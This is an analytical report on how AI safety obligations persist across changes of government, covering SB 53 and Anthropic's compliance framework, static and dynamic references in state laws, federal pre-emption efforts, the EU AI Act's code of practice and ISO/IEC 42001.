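A company can tie existing work to a new law, as Anthropic did with SB 53. In December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The new framework, written to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, covers cyberattacks, four kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also describes how the company ranks models' capabilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says the older policy sometimes goes beyond the law or differs from it.

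California can seek a penalty if Anthropic fails to follow its compliance framework, but the company presumably expects to remain free to change its scaling policy, which it updated in February 2026. Any developer with both kinds of document has a reason to put only what the law requires in the enforceable one and its more ambitious promises in the other.

Anthropic's website distinguishes its voluntary scaling policy from its frontier AI framework under SB 53, but the distinction may be less clear in court. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the scaling policy fairly well. The act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. Anthropic could therefore be liable for falsely claiming to have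 run a test under its voluntary policy, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

If a court struck down SB 53, Anthropic's compliance framework would lose one of its sources. The company would probably continue most of the tests in it, because it was already assessing models for weapons risks before the 2023 order. For a developer that had never done such tests, the statute might be the only reason to start.

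### Static and dynamic references

A law that refers to another document can adopt one fixed version, which is a static reference, or whatever version is current, which is a dynamic reference. Later revisions to the document affect the law only if the reference is dynamic. An unrelated aviation rule, on the Federal Register page where the 2024 reporting proposal begins, makes a static reference to a European safety directive by citing its number and its date, 19 February 2024. If the European regulator revised the directive, American airlines would still have to follow the old version until their own regulator changed the rule.

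The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains a dynamic reference to NIST's Generative AI Profile. The act bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation itself, for example through red-teaming. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of the profile or with another recognised framework. Complying with the profile is not a defence unless the company also found the violation.

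Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed the act in June 2025, five months after the revocation, giving a place in Texas law to a document that existed because of Biden's order.

The wording also gives NIST influence over Texas law. Suppose a company in Dallas reviews its hiring software in 2028 and finds a violation. If NIST has by then removed harmful bias from the profile's twelve risks, the company could use the defence by complying with the current version, without having managed that risk, even though the Texas legislature never voted on the change. If the act had named the July 2024 version, the company would still need to deal with bias, but it could ignore any useful additions since then, such as tests for agents. If NIST withdrew the profile without replacing it, a court might have to decide whether a withdrawn document has a most recent version, though the company could probably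 still use the defence by complying with another recognised framework, which the act also allows.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also used a dynamic reference. It gave companies credit for following the latest version of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. The new law drops the focus on high-risk systems and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The repeal ended the credit, so companies lost that reason to follow the AI RMF even though NIST had not changed it.

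Dynamic references can also raise a constitutional problem. Courts in some states have held that a legislature may not hand its power to an outside body by adopting that body's future rules in advance. The objection is weaker where the reference only offers companies an optional defence, as in Texas.

Legislators can soften the effect of a dynamic reference. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. When the publisher revises the framework, a business has a year to adopt the new version, which also gives legislators time to object.

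Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own rules, but only if it is at least roughly as strict. The office must end this arrangement if the federal standard no longer meets that condition. So if a future administration weakened an accepted standard too far, California's rules would apply again once the office had acted. New York has a similar clause.

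California treats its definitions the same way. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Its recommendation must align with federal law or regulation as far as this suits the purposes of SB 53. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They could not do so under the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409.

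### Two earlier cases

Federal climate policy provides a longer test of static references. The social cost of carbon is an estimate in dollars of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. A working group of federal agencies published the first common figures in 2010 and updated them several times. Trump disbanded the group by executive order in March 2017 and withdrew its documents, after which agencies used figures of roughly $1 to $7 per tonne. Biden restored the group on 20 January 2021, and it returned to a central figure of $51. Trump abolished it on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the 2023 order on AI.

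Some states continued to use the withdrawn figures. New York and Illinois had built them into subsidies for nuclear power stations in 2016. In 2019, Washington State's legislature required electric utilities to use the figures in a particular table of the working group's August 2016 report, with a 2.5% discount rate and adjustments for inflation. Trump had withdrawn that report two years earlier. Because the statute identifies the table by title and date, later federal reversals have not changed the figures that Washington utilities must use.

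The drawback is that the number is old. For emissions in 2020, the table gives $62 per tonne in 2007 dollars, or about $76 in 2020 dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, which used newer research and a lower discount rate, was $190. Washington's static reference protected the state from the low federal figures but also kept it from automatically adopting the higher estimate.

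California and New York also copied the order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes. The White House can't revoke it there, but technical change can still make it outdated. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had crossed the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models behind the frontier will cross it, while better training methods may produce dangerous models below it. The revenue limit addresses only the first problem, by exempting smaller companies from the main duties. California's yearly review could address both, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass.

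NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had a smoother history. President Barack Obama ordered NIST to develop it in February 2013, and the first version appeared a year later. In December 2014 the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary standards of this kind. In May 2017 President Trump, from the other party, ordered federal agencies to use the framework "or any successor document", which is a dynamic reference. NIST published version 2.0 in 2024, and it remains in use under Trump's second administration.

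No president revoked the 2013 order, so nobody knows whether the framework would have survived without the 2014 statute. Cybersecurity also had support in both parties, and companies were already using the framework when Congress acted. The social cost of carbon had no federal statute behind it and was also the subject of a bitter dispute over climate policy, so comparing the two cases does not separate the effect of the statute from the effect of politics.

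The AI RMF had a stronger legal start than the Cybersecurity Framework because Congress called for it in a statute before NIST wrote it. The statute was part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. It requires the framework to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthy AI, including "fairness" and "bias". In the revision now under way, NIST can rewrite the passages on those subjects but would find it hard to justify leaving the subjects out. It has more freedom to remove misinformation and climate change, which are not on the statute's list.

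### How long AI statutes have lasted

Colorado's experience suggests that evaluators should not always prefer a statute to an executive order, even though a statute is harder to undo. Governor Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, and its duties were to begin in February 2026. Legislators postponed them to June 2026 and then replaced the act before that date, so its main duties never took effect. The 2023 order was in force for only fifteen months, less time than Colorado's act lasted, but in that time NIST wrote its guidance and Commerce sent its survey.

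New York also replaced the first version of its RAISE Act before any developer had to comply with it. In both states the legislature acted before the law took effect, when companies had a strong reason to lobby against it and nobody yet relied on it. SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it. A short delay may protect a law, but there are few cases, and legislators may have left SB 53 alone because it was milder than the Colorado act.

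The federal government has tried to weaken state laws as well. Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify the ones the administration considers onerous. It also tells agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws. Finally, it calls for a federal law to override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

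None of this repeals a state law. Only a court or Congress can override SB 53 from outside California. A court might strike it down for placing too heavy a burden on trade between states, or for violating the First Amendment by forcing companies to make disclosures. Congress could pre-empt it, meaning override it by federal statute, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

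Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a tax bill. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework in March 2026, but Congress had passed no general pre-emption law by early December. A later president could revoke Executive Order 14365 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

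Trump's order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, but it may have influenced what states were willing to pass. The Act's final text is much closer to California's law than the original was, though Hochul may have wanted consistent rules for companies or been responding to their lobbying, regardless of the order. The dispute continued into the autumn of 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension in American AI governance in late September, as Newsom considered that year's bills.

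### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it requires some developers to test their models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face European duties but fall outside SB 53. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

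Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no other binding evaluation duty on model developers in its sample, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions it examined were in binding law.

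The duty is still vague. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out that the act gives little guidance on what an evaluation should contain. They find the same in the AI RMF, which calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not define how much testing is enough. They think regulators leave this open deliberately, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. As a result, a developer and a regulator can disagree about whether a test was good enough, and the law gives them no way to settle it.

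The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. Harmful manipulation is not among the catastrophic risks in SB 53, so Anthropic probably included it in its compliance framework because of the European code.

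Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. The code therefore falls between a company's pledge, like those made to the G7 or in Seoul, and a law. The duty to test would remain even if the companies that signed the code lost interest in it. The code is also temporary, since under the act, formal European standards are meant to take over much of its role.

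People disagree about whether European law affects what American developers test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes two positions. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers extra paperwork, so the EU's influence stops at its borders. On the other, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for tests, because once a developer has measured whether a model can help with a biological weapon, the result applies in every country. The developer may still choose to publish that result only where the law requires it.

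European law has also faced delays. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The main duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anton Leicht, a critic cited in the same study, argues that the act has faltered, given the repeated delays and the political difficulty of enforcing it against frontier developers. The delays support his view for high-risk systems, but the rules most relevant to frontier safety tests were not postponed.

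No American president can revoke the EU AI Act, so it is a useful second source for an American evaluator's tests. But an evaluator that relies on it is exposed to European politics instead. For example, a bank that had replaced section 10.1 of the 2023 order with the act's rules on credit decisions as the basis for its tests would have found those rules postponed.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is less closely tied to any government. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards bodies, published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An accredited auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. Anthropic has this certification and lists it among its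 risk assessment methods on its commitments page.

The standard requires an organisation to assess AI risks, consider effects on people and society, check that its systems work as intended, and correct problems. The organisation decides which risks matter and what level is acceptable, so a hospital and a frontier laboratory can hold the same certificate for very different work. If a developer's procedures require a test of biological capabilities before each release, an auditor can ask for the records and report a failure if staff skipped the test. If the procedures never mention biological weapons, the auditor may question whether the risk assessment was thorough, but the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set a passing score.

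The standard's generality helps it last, because it contains little that a new administration would want to remove. It also limits how much a customer can learn from a certificate about a model's safety. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and a certificate can form part of that description. It can't replace the assessments of catastrophic risk that the law also requires them to summarise.

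References to ISO/IEC 42001 usually include the year of the edition. A contract that requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 makes a static reference to that edition, while one that omits the year leaves room for argument about whether later editions apply. ISO and IEC normally review a standard at least every five years, so this one is due for review by the end of 2028, regardless of who is US president.
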